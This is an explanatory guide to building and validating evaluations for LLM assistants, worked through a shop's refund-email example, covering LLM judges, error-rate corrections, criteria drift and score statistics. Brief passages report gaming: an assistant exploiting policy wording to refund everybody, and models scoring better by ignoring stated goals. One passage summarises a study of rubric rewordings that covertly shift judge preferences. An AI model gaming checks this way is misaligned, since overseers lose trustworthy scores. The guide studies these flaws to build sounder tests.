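For the test itself, the shop draws 100 fresh emails from last year, and the head of customer support writes down the right decision for each. Anthropic considers a case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The shop can check this by having one of her colleagues judge 20 emails independently. Suppose the two disagree about a customer whose 30 days ran out on a public holiday. Husain and Shankar would have them identify the rule that caused the disagreement, write a clearer one and relabel the affected cases. If they still disagreed, one expert would decide and record the reason.

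It is safer for the head of customer support to write her own 100 decisions first and then look at where they differ from a model's, even though the model could draft them all from the policy in a few minutes. If she starts from the model's drafts, she may approve them without enough thought, and the test will contain the same misreadings of the policy that it is supposed to catch.

Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, an output that passes every grader. This proves the task is solvable and the graders work. If a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken.

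The cases have to cover both sides of each decision. If the shop tested only emails where the customer deserves a refund, an assistant that refunded everybody would score 100%. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. It needed questions that require a search, such as ones about the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the test.

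Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find good approaches that nobody anticipated. Yet its example of a refund test requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, issue no more than 100 in refunds and send a confirmation. The identity check is a sensible exception, because an agent that skipped it could still refund the right person, and the result would look the same as if it had checked.

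### Real and synthetic cases

Real emails show what customers write, but the shop has none about the sofas it has just started selling. A language model can make some up. In one example from Husain's 2024 guide, GPT-4 wrote 50 different instructions for creating contacts that an estate agent might give an assistant.

Models tend to write generic and repetitive test questions when simply asked for some. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend choosing a few dimensions along which real requests vary. For the shop, these could be the product, the reason for the return and the customer's mood. A person writes about 20 combinations, such as "sofa, doesn't fit through the door, furious". The model adds more combinations and then, in a separate step, turns each one into an email. Four products, five reasons and three moods make 60 combinations, and the shop can throw out the ones that make no sense.

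The head of customer support still has to work out the right decision for each email. She may find that the policy doesn't say who pays to collect a sofa that won't fit through the door, which is useful to know before a customer asks.

Husain and Shankar warn that synthetic cases can't be used to measure how common a failure is, and that they are unreliable for legal and medical documents, rarer languages and groups of users that models have little information about. So the shop should score its synthetic sofa emails separately. If it mixed 30 of them with the 100 real emails, sofas would make up almost a quarter of the score, even if only 2% of the emails it receives were about sofas.

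Some firms may not be allowed to read their customers' messages. Husain and Shankar would first look for real conversations that the firm may inspect, such as those customers agree to share. If there are none, experts who are allowed to see the data can read it, or the firm can remove personal details from the traces. They would use invented cases only as a last resort.

YourBench, a free tool from the AI company Hugging Face, generates a whole test from a user's documents (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025). It cuts the documents into passages and has language models write questions and answers, each supported by quotations from the text. It then removes near-duplicates and questions whose quotations don't match the source. To check the tool, the team used a small amount of source text to recreate seven subject tests from the public benchmark MMLU. This cost less than $15 in total,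 and the new tests ranked the models in the same order as the originals.

That result shows that generated questions can separate stronger models from weaker ones on textbook knowledge, but not that every question is sound or that the method would find the failures a shop cares about. From the refund policy, such a tool might generate a question about how many days a customer has to return a kettle. The assistant could answer correctly and still wrongly refuse the next customer who returns an opened box. The tool also can't generate questions about what the staff know but have never written down.

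### Graders, scales and splitting the cases

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with a language model where necessary, and with people mainly to check the other two. The refund test is already divided this way, and code can also check the payments. Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each type of failure, so the shop would use separate judges for the decision, the reason and the next step.

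Husain and Shankar also prefer pass/fail verdicts to a scale from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. They add that a scale needs more cases to reveal a real difference. That is doubtful as a general rule, because reducing five grades to two discards information. It could be true if the grades are very inconsistent, but Husain and Shankar give no figures.

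In *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, which Willison summarises on his blog, Husain asks the expert to explain each pass or fail in enough detail for a new employee to understand it. These explanations can later serve as examples in the judge's prompt.

Anthropic wants partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and should score higher. The shop can combine the two views by giving each part its own pass/fail check and reporting both how many emails pass every check and how many pass each one. Husain and Shankar suggest almost the same thing. They dislike weighted averages because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what has improved for users.

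A third method is to show the judge two replies and ask which is better. Willison quotes six practitioners who found that this tends to give more stable results than rating on a scale. It works for choosing between two prompts, but both replies could be bad, so the shop can't use it to determine whether the assistant is ready for customers.

Finally, the shop splits the 100 emails into an optimisation set of 60 and a held-out set of 40. A script can assign the emails at random, and a model can look for near-duplicates, such as two emails from one customer about the same kettle, which should go in the same set. The 80 emails from the error analysis can't go into the held-out set because the shop has already used them to shape the prompt. The shop can still use the failures among them to check that old faults haven't returned.

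### Trying it on a leasing assistant

In September 2026, Husain and his colleague Isaac Flath tried Anthropic's new plugin for Claude Code on a live stream. They gave it conversations from an assistant that helps people rent apartments.

The plugin was good at finding problems. It identified failures in formatting, in handing callers over to a person and in other aspects of voice conversations. Husain called this the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in one pass. He had three complaints:

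- The plugin pushed them to create a test before they had looked at the data. Claude listed several possible failures, recommended the rules for transferring calls, and asked them to choose. They couldn't tell whether this was a real problem or an important one, but accepted the recommendation because they expected that most users would.
- It asked them to approve verdicts without showing them enough. Claude put long conversations into a text file and asked them to report wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it gave them only totals and asked whether they would have scored any case differently. They eventually had Claude build a web page for reviewing the conversations.
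- The resulting grader covered too much. It checked whether the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once, transferred the call immediately, stayed silent afterwards and avoided talking about its own tools. A call passed only if it met all four conditions. Three of them needed only code, and one needed an LLM judge.

The plugin could do much of the work, but it asked for human decisions at the wrong moments. People who haven't read any conversations have to rely on the menu to decide whether call transfers matter, whereas reading 30 would let them judge for themselves.

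Husain decided not to use the plugin for now. His test was one session on one product, and he didn't measure how many of the failures it found were real or how many it missed. He also teaches a course and gives away tools based on a different workflow. But the faults are easy to see in his screenshots, and the plugin's developer told him he would change it in response.

People also tend to write rules before they look at failures. In *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps*, Peter Yang (2026) describes how Husain and Shankar reviewed the tests he had built for an AI tool that helps him produce his podcast. He had set many rules in advance, such as a length of 240 to 330 characters for each takeaway, but had almost no tests based on the changes he made to the AI's drafts. They told him to run the tool on 10 to 20 past interviews and compare its output with his final edits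 before turning any failure into a test.

### A specialist and a class of students

Dave Guarino works on AI systems that help people apply for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme formerly known as food stamps. In February 2025, Willison summarised the first part of Guarino's account of building a test for these systems. General models have some knowledge of the programme, but they can easily make mistakes about the eligibility details that applicants depend on.

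Before writing any code, Guarino asked many different models about SNAP and noted which answers were good, mediocre or bad. He found this a much faster way to build a useful set of cases than starting with automated tests. The method depends on his knowing the subject. In 2025, for example, most states did not apply the federal limit on an applicant's savings. An answer that quotes the federal limit would look correct to a layperson, but it could discourage someone who is entitled to help.

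In *Teaching the New Loop*, Andy Hall reports that his students at Stanford each produced a first draft of a personal evaluation in one three-hour session. They had practised with Claude Code for a couple of weeks and had credit for a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each student chose something they cared about, such as whether models understand cultural nuances across languages, wrote a rubric based on their own beliefs, and ranked leading models by their scores.

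Hall calls the results spectacular. He doesn't report whether the graders agreed with the students' own verdicts, or whether rerunning the tests gave the same rankings. The class shows that people with a little training can build a working test in an afternoon, but not that the tests were accurate. Hall thinks the work succeeded because the students already knew and cared about their subjects, and that courses like his should come after ones that teach such knowledge. He also found it important to have a tutor in the room who could diagnose a broken agent in thirty seconds.

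Several of the fifteen final projects grew out of these evaluations. One used either a multiple-choice questionnaire or a guided conversation to turn parents' wishes into rules for a child's chatbot. According to Hall, the chatbots with rules from conversations refused all 24 hostile prompts that the questionnaire versions had failed to refuse. If the students picked those prompts because the questionnaire versions had failed on them, the comparison favored the conversation versions. The students would also need to test the questionnaire versions on prompts that the conversation versions failed to refuse.

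### Should the test come before the system?

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes tests for a planned ability before its agent has it. Two engineers who read the same specification can interpret unusual cases differently, and writing a test makes them resolve the difference. Anthropic often builds features in the hope that models will be good enough for them in a few months. When a new model arrives, running the tests quickly shows which of those features it is good enough for.

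Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests first. They argue that a language model can fail in countless ways, so a team that starts with tests will waste effort on errors that never occur. They make an exception for clear constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor.

In practice the two camps differ less than this suggests. Anthropic also tells teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and to turn users' bug reports into test cases. Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, wrote in December 2024 that the tests should come first, followed by a prompt that passes them. But as Willison quotes her, the first step is to collect messages where the model fails, which requires someone to have seen it fail. OpenAI starts with experts' examples of good outputs and then studies the errors of an early version.

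The remaining disagreement is about how much a team can know in advance. The refund shop knows its policy, so the head of customer support can settle the 100 decisions before anyone builds an assistant. The software doesn't affect whether a customer with an opened box should get her money back.

The shop knows much less about what will be wrong with the replies. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that passes refunds to a person, exactly as the policy requires. The team might realise how much this frustrates customers only after reading several conversations. People's standards often change like this as they read, which researchers call criteria drift. The shop therefore does best to write the decisions first and the rubric for the replies after the error analysis.

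A test based on observed failures also becomes outdated when the system changes. A new model may stop leaving out the next step but start writing three-paragraph apologies, which the existing checks would not catch. Husain and Shankar advise repeating the error analysis on at least 100 fresh traces after every major change, and reading 10 to 20 traces a week in between.

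## Does the grader judge as the user would?

The head of customer support can't read every reply the assistant writes, so an LLM judge grades most of them for her. Its verdicts are useful only if they match the ones she would have given. Her own verdicts may also change over time because of criteria drift, in which people revise their criteria as they grade more outputs.

### Standards that change during grading

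In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" after testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people build graders. EvalGen has a language model read the user's prompt and suggest pass/fail criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The model then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those marks.

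Nine practitioners who had built on language models tried the tool. They had up to 40 minutes to build graders for a system that picks out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and describes each in a sentence. They thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, at first failed any output whose extracted entities were not all proper nouns. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". One participant gave bad marks to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier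 marks.

Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. If the finding is right, people can't write a complete rubric before seeing any outputs. They can start with a rough standard, grade some outputs, improve the standard and go back over the earlier ones.

The study had only nine participants, who worked on someone else's task in 40-minute sessions. The head of customer support has handled refunds for years, so her standards may well move less. But she has to judge whether a reply will satisfy an angry customer, which is harder than the participants' task of picking names out of tweets. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever settle completely, because participants adapted them to the model's output, and a new model would produce different output. They point out that teachers also revise their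 marking schemes as they see more students' work, but the sessions were too short to show what happens after a month.

Nobody seems to have published a replication with more people or with experts grading their own product. Later work tends to start from the finding. For example, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool based on the idea that people discover their criteria by working with outputs.

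Criteria drift can be an improvement or a lowering of standards. A head of customer support who notices after 30 replies that customers need to know when the money will arrive has learned something about her goal. If she stops minding three-paragraph apologies because every reply has one, she has only got used to the model. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be either. To tell which, she could ask herself whether she would accept the same reply from a new member of staff.

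For the refund test, drift matters more for the replies than for the decisions, which mostly follow from the policy. If the head of customer support grades 100 replies in one afternoon, she may hold the fifth and the ninety-fifth to different standards, and no judge can match both. So whenever she changes the rubric, she needs to regrade the earlier replies. The shop also has to rescore the old version of the assistant before comparing it with the new one, or a stricter rubric will make the new version look worse than it is. To measure her consistency, the shop can have her regrade 20 old replies a few weeks later, with her first verdicts hidden. If she gives the same verdict on only 17, the shop shouldn't expect a judge to agree with her on 19.

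### Checking a judge against an expert

To check the judge, the shop has it grade replies that the head of customer support has already graded, without showing it her verdicts. How often the two agree can be a badly misleading measure when most replies are good. If she passes 90 of 100 replies, a judge that passes everything agrees with her 90% of the time, though it catches none of the 10 she failed.

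Two other numbers avoid the problem. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the replies she passed that the judge also passes. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of the replies she failed that the judge also fails. This table compares the useless judge with a fairly good one, using invented figures:

| | Judge that passes everything | Fairly good judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies it passes (of 90) | 90 | 81 |
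| Bad replies it fails (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement with the expert | 90% | 89% |
| TPR | 100% | 90% |
| TNR | 0% | 80% |
| TPR + TNR − 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the shop chose by agreement, it would pick the useless judge. The last row is Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the expert's and 1 for a perfect judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of TPR and TNR, which ranks them in the same order as J. Neither measure depends on what share of the replies are good.

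The shop has to measure the TNR deliberately, because people tend not to notice when a grader is too lenient. When EvalGen's users inspected their finished graders, eight of the nine searched the failed outputs for any that deserved to pass. Only one checked whether the graders had caught the bad outputs.

EvalGen's graders were rather weak by this standard. Shankar and colleagues tried the tool on 100 product descriptions that two of them had graded by hand. After learning from 16 of those grades, its graders caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also failed 39% of the good ones, so J was 0.34. On 84 summaries of calls between doctors and patients, they caught only a third of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones, for a J of 0.23. These tests used models from early 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, a grader fitted automatically to the user's own grades can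 miss most of the outputs the user dislikes.

A judge that usually agrees with the expert can also rank two versions of the shop's assistant in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate the worst case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. A judge that agrees with the expert on 90% of replies may make all its mistakes in one direction, which puts the score 10 points too high or too low. If it is too generous to one version and too harsh on the other, it can rank the worse one first even when the true gap is nearly 20 points. To rule out a wrong ranking for versions two points apart, the judge would have to agree with the expert more than 99% of the time. In practice, mistakes usually cancel out in part, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they do.

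### Correcting the judge's score

If the shop knows the TPR and TNR, it can correct the judge's pass rate. The judge passes most of the good replies and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × TPR + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving this for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.8 and an observed pass rate of 75%, the true pass rate is (0.75 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.7, or about 79%. At that rate, about 786 of 1,000 replies are good. The judge passes 707 of the good ones and 43 of the 214 bad ones, for a total of 750, which matches the observed 75%.

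Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that uncorrected scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. For the judge in this example, the dividing line is a true pass rate of 67%, where the two kinds of mistake balance.

Real improvements therefore look smaller than they are. If the assistant's true pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, the measured rate rises only from 62% to 76%. The measured change equals the true change multiplied by J, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

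The corrected 79% is much less certain than it looks, because the TPR and TNR are estimates too. Suppose the shop measured them on 50 replies that the head of customer support had passed and 30 that she had failed, and the judge then passed 75 of 100 new replies. Lee and colleagues' formula, which accounts for error in the TPR, the TNR and the judge's pass rate, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 96%. Grading thousands more replies with the judge would shrink the margin of error only from about 17 points to 11, because the remaining error comes from estimating the TPR and TNR on just 80 labelled replies.

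Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad examples first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of, to get a narrower interval from the same number of labels. In the shop's case, most replies are good, so uncertainty about the TPR adds far more to the interval's width than uncertainty about the TNR. Labelling extra good replies would therefore narrow it more, and they are easier to find. This applies to estimating the overall pass rate, but the shop still needs enough bad replies to find out whether the judge catches them at all, as Husain and Shankar advise.

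If the shop had only one version to assess, it could skip the judge. The head of customer support could read 80 of that version's replies, chosen at random, and get a margin of error of about 9 points, which is better than 17. A judge saves work when the shop wants to compare dozens of versions and can use the same 80 labels for all of them.

### Reusing labels, and how many a judge can save

Reusing the labels is safe only if the judge's error rates are the same for every version. Lee and colleagues show that the correction then still works when the share of good replies changes. But a new version of the assistant may fail in ways that the judge is worse at spotting. Suppose it starts writing smooth, confident replies that leave out the next step, and the judge's TNR falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If the true pass rate is still 79%, the observed rate rises to 81%, and correcting it with the old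 error rates gives 88%, so the shop would see a false gain of 9 points.

Something similar happens with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. One comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In mathematics, the judges' error rates were more alike for the two models, and the corrections worked fairly well.

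Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before relying on a corrected comparison. In his simulations, once J differed enough between systems, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one. A low J also makes the correction less reliable, because it divides by J and so magnifies any error in the other figures. Error rates can differ between kinds of case, such as kettles and sofas. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds these separate error rates into the estimate.

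The safer approach is to collect some fresh human labels for each version. The judge grades all 1,000 replies, and the head of customer support grades a random 100 of them. If she passes 79 of those and the judge passes 75 of the same 100, the shop adds 4 points to the judge's score on the other 900. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many replies the judge grades.

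The saving depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the expert's. Under their formula, the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 makes each human label worth about 1.8 labels when the true pass rate is 79%. The head of customer support could read 56 replies instead of 100 and estimate the pass rate about as precisely. The limit of one half doesn't strictly apply to this judge, because it is right about 88% of the time, more often than the assistant, but the saving is still less than half.

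In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. This is a problem for companies that build the leading models, because they have no stronger model to use as a judge. But a shop that runs a cheap assistant can pay for a better model to judge it. Some checks are also much easier than the task itself. For example, even a modest model may reliably detect whether a reply mentions a next step.

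### How judges go wrong

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people, so running it twice and comparing the verdicts isn't enough to test it. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models that run on an ordinary computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect), and LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average.

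The judges and the model that wrote the answers, a version of GPT-2, are all old and small, so the weak correlations are little evidence about current leading models. The point about consistency still applies to any judge, because a program that gave every answer 70 would be perfectly consistent.

A judge can also misapply the rating scale. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tested judges on replies from online shops' chatbots, each rated from 1 to 5 by three people. For toxicity, 5 meant polite and 1 meant abusive. Given a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the scale. Its agreement with the human ratings was −0.54, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Reversing its scores raised the agreement to 0.39. The Qwen models they tested gave almost every reply a 1 or a 2.

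The longer guidelines written for the human raters raised agreement on toxicity for all four models, and Llama's reached 0.64. Results on bias and personalisation were mixed, so a longer rubric doesn't always help. Training a small add-on to each judge on the human ratings helped more consistently. With it, one 9-billion-parameter model agreed with people more closely than two of OpenAI's models did. However, Janusko and colleagues trained two variants of each add-on and reported whichever did better on the test set, which inflates the results a little. They also had 9,615 rated replies to train on. A shop with 100 rated replies would do better to read the judge's scores for a few obviously good and obviously bad ones, which is enough to catch a reversed scale.

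Even a judge that has passed validation may fail on other kinds of case. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that pick the better of two responses. They found rewordings of the rubric that preserved the judge's agreement with human preferences on the validation data but reduced it on a different set of data. On that second set, accuracy fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and up to 27.9% for harmlessness. They call this rubric-induced preference drift. The rewordings looked like ordinary improvements, and models trained on the altered judge's verdicts picked up its preferences.

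Ding and colleagues were looking for harmful edits, so their figures show how bad the problem can get, not how often it happens by accident. But people often edit rubrics, and they usually check the result on whatever labelled data they have. If all the shop's labelled replies are about kitchenware, it might add "prefer brief replies" to the rubric and see no change in agreement. The judge could then fail sofa replies that need four sentences to explain a collection. In the experiments, using several judges, adding examples to the rubric and validating on more than one source each reduced the effect but did not remove it. The shop needs some labelled replies for every kind of email that matters to it.

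A fixed judge can also come to agree less with the people it stands in for because the cases have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. For example, the shop may start selling abroad and receive different emails. Criteria drift, by contrast, is a change in the person's standards. After either kind of drift, last year's TPR and TNR no longer apply, and the head of customer support has to grade a fresh sample.

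Asking a second model to check the first doesn't replace the user. Shankar and colleagues describe a preprint by MIT researchers which claimed that GPT-4 could ace the university's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Other people debunked it within hours, partly because it had relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers. Two different models may also miss the same errors. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that using models to evaluate models can add uncertainty unless the evaluation is anchored in human verdicts or the task itself.

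Anthropic suggests instructing the judge to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information for a verdict, so that it doesn't make one up. A person can then read those cases.

### When good work fails the test

The expert's labels, treated so far as the truth, can also be wrong, especially when she wrote them before seeing what the system can do. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the flight-booking task by finding the customer a helpful loophole that the test's designers hadn't anticipated. The task comes from τ2-bench, a public benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays the support agent.

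A high TPR doesn't prevent this, because the grader may match the answer key perfectly when the key itself is wrong. In the refund test, a customer might ask for her money back two days too late. The golden set's answer is "refuse", so if the assistant notices that the kettle is still under the manufacturer's warranty and arranges a free replacement, the code marks this as wrong.

Anthropic also describes a fault that the research group METR found in some of its own tasks. Agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the stated goal got better marks.

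Mistakes of this kind do more harm as systems improve. Dorner and colleagues prove that a weak grader can completely reverse the ranking of systems better than itself. If a grader gets 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and uses its own answers as the key, a model that makes exactly the same 16 mistakes scores 100, and a model that makes no mistakes scores 84.

The remedy is to read the failures. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of the traces. It expects failures to seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent did wrong. When the head of customer support reads the kettle trace, she may decide that a warranty replacement is better than a refusal. She would then change the rule for all such cases and regrade the earlier versions of the assistant. If the assistant had instead found wording in the policy that let it refund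 everybody, she would still count that as a failure and fix the policy.

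## How much do chance and repeated use inflate the score?

Even if the grader made no mistakes, the refund test's score would depend partly on luck. The shop might have drawn an easier set of 100 emails, and the assistant may answer the same email well on one run and badly on the next. If the shop runs the test once, luck is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But if the shop tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best, luck inflates the score because the shop tends to pick a version that got lucky.

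### How far off a single score can be

The assistant handled 70 of the 100 emails correctly. Another random 100 from the same year might have given 66 or 73. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate p on n cases, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points either way, from 61% to 79%.

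The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of emails, so the shop would need 400 emails to halve it and about 900 to reduce it to 3 points. Its held-out set of 40 has a margin of 14 points. The formula assumes that the emails are independent. Ten emails about one faulty batch of kettles will tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated emails would.

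People who test language models have often left out error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests and explains how to calculate them.

### Comparing two versions email by email

Suppose the shop edits the prompt and the score on the same 100 emails rises from 70 to 77. If the two versions had answered different sets of emails, the standard error of the difference would be 6.2 points, almost as large as the gain. With the same emails, a hard one tends to lower both scores, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing the two results email by email.

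Suppose 12 emails went from fail to pass and 5 went from pass to fail. The standard error of the difference is then √((0.17 − 0.07²) / 100), or 4.1 points. The shop can also calculate an exact probability from the 17 emails that changed, since the other 83 don't show which version is better. If the edit made no real difference, each change was equally likely to be an improvement or a setback, like a coin toss. The probability of 12 or more heads in 17 tosses is 7.2%, and the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is 14%. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability is below 5%, so this 7-point gain doesn't qualify.

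The same gain would be much more convincing if seven emails had improved and none had got worse. All seven would change in the same direction, better or worse, only 1.6% of the time by chance. The shop therefore needs to record which emails changed, as well as the total.

A small change in the total score often hides many changes in individual results. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, studied automatic prompt optimisation, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt of another and keeps a version that scores well. They call the number of cases whose result changed "churn". On 49 questions about hearsay evidence, optimisation changed the total by one correct answer for each of the two models they tested, but 17 results changed for one model and 13 for the other.

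Test scores rose in seven of Mitra and Mahmud's nine combinations of model and benchmark, but only two of the rises are significant by the coin-toss test. In one, 10 cases improved and none got worse, and in the other, 12 improved and 2 got worse. The most changes came in a set of multiple-choice exams, where 31 answers improved and 23 got worse, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The shop's best guess is that its edit helped, and it can reasonably keep the edit if doing so has no drawbacks. But it can't be confident that it has gained 7 points. With about this much churn, it would need roughly 260 emails to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point gain, and roughly 1,500 for a 3-point gain.

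Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which seems to conflict with these numbers. Its reason is that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small test can detect. If a new tool lets the assistant look up orders for the first time, a test of 30 emails will probably show the effect. Anthropic adds that a more mature agent may need a larger test to detect smaller effects.

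### Running the same version twice

An assistant can also get a different score on the same emails without any change to its prompt. Suppose it always handles 60 of the 100 emails correctly, always fails 20, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its scores will average 70, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Two runs of the same prompt would differ by four points or more about a quarter of the time. The score rose from 70 to 74 when the shop added its sentence about opened boxes, but running the old prompt again could have produced the same rise.

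Variation between runs also produces churn. In this example, the results for about ten emails would change between two runs of an identical prompt. This may explain some of the churn that Mitra and Mahmud found, although they ran the models at the setting that makes outputs least random.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between runs from variation due to which questions are in the test. Averaging several runs reduces only the first kind. If the shop ran the assistant ten times on each email, the error from run to run would fall from 2.2 points to 0.7. However, the standard error of its estimate for all customers' emails would fall only from 4.6 to 4.1, because it would still have the same 100 emails. Repeated runs are therefore most useful for comparing two versions on the same cases. The paper found that combining repeated runs with case-by-case comparison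 lets testers detect differences several times smaller.

Counting repeated runs as new emails would make the shop's score look more precise than it is. If the shop ran the 100 emails five times and counted 500 results, the simple formula would give a standard error of 2.0 points, about half the real 4.1. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one when a test samples the same item repeatedly. Mistakes like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by a researcher named Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

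Anthropic describes two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

These measures can distinguish between two assistants that would each score about 70% on a single run. One might always handle the same 70 emails correctly and always fail the other 30, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. The other might have a 70% chance on every email, which gives it a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%. The first probably lacks some piece of information, while the second is erratic, so the shop would fix them in different ways.

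Pass@k is appropriate when something can pick out the successful attempt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave three models five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average score rose from 67.6% to 82.0% when the benchmark's tests picked the winning attempt, but only from 68.2% to 72.3% when each model had to choose among its own attempts. The refund shop sends one reply to each customer and has no answer key for new emails, so pass@k would make its assistant look better than it is.

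Anthropic considers pass^k especially important for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time. But only the ordinary pass rate matters to a customer who writes once. Pass^k matters more to someone who uses an agent repeatedly, such as a colleague who asks it for the sales figures every morning.

### Keeping the best of fifty

Suppose the shop writes 50 prompts, runs each on the 100 emails, and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that each prompt would handle 70% of customers' emails correctly. If luck affects each prompt independently, the scores are roughly 50 draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4.6.

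The probability that one draw falls below a point x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x), so the probability that all 50 do is Φ(x)⁵⁰. This reaches one half when Φ(x) is about 0.986, which means that x is about 2.2. The average of the highest draw is slightly larger:

expected maximum = ∫ x × 50 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁴⁹ dx ≈ 2.25

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at x, and the integral runs over all values of x. The winning prompt therefore scores about 80% on average (70 + 2.25 × 4.6). On new emails it averages 70%, like the other prompts.

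The next table shows how many points luck adds, on average, to the highest-scoring version's score when every version has a true rate of 70%. It uses the same normal approximation, which slightly overstates the figures for the smallest test.

| Versions tried | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

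Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions. Going from 10 versions to 50 adds only about 3 points on a test of 100 cases. If the shop uses the held-out set to choose a version, it inflates that score too. Picking the best of five finalists on the 40 held-out emails could add 8 points.

Real prompts usually inflate the score less than this, because they resemble each other. If the 100 emails happen to be easy, all 50 prompts benefit, and only luck that differs between prompts affects which one the shop picks. Suppose all 50 prompts behave as in the earlier example, where 60 emails always pass, 20 always fail and 20 are a coin toss. Their scores then vary by only 2.2 points, and the best one averages 75% instead of 80%.

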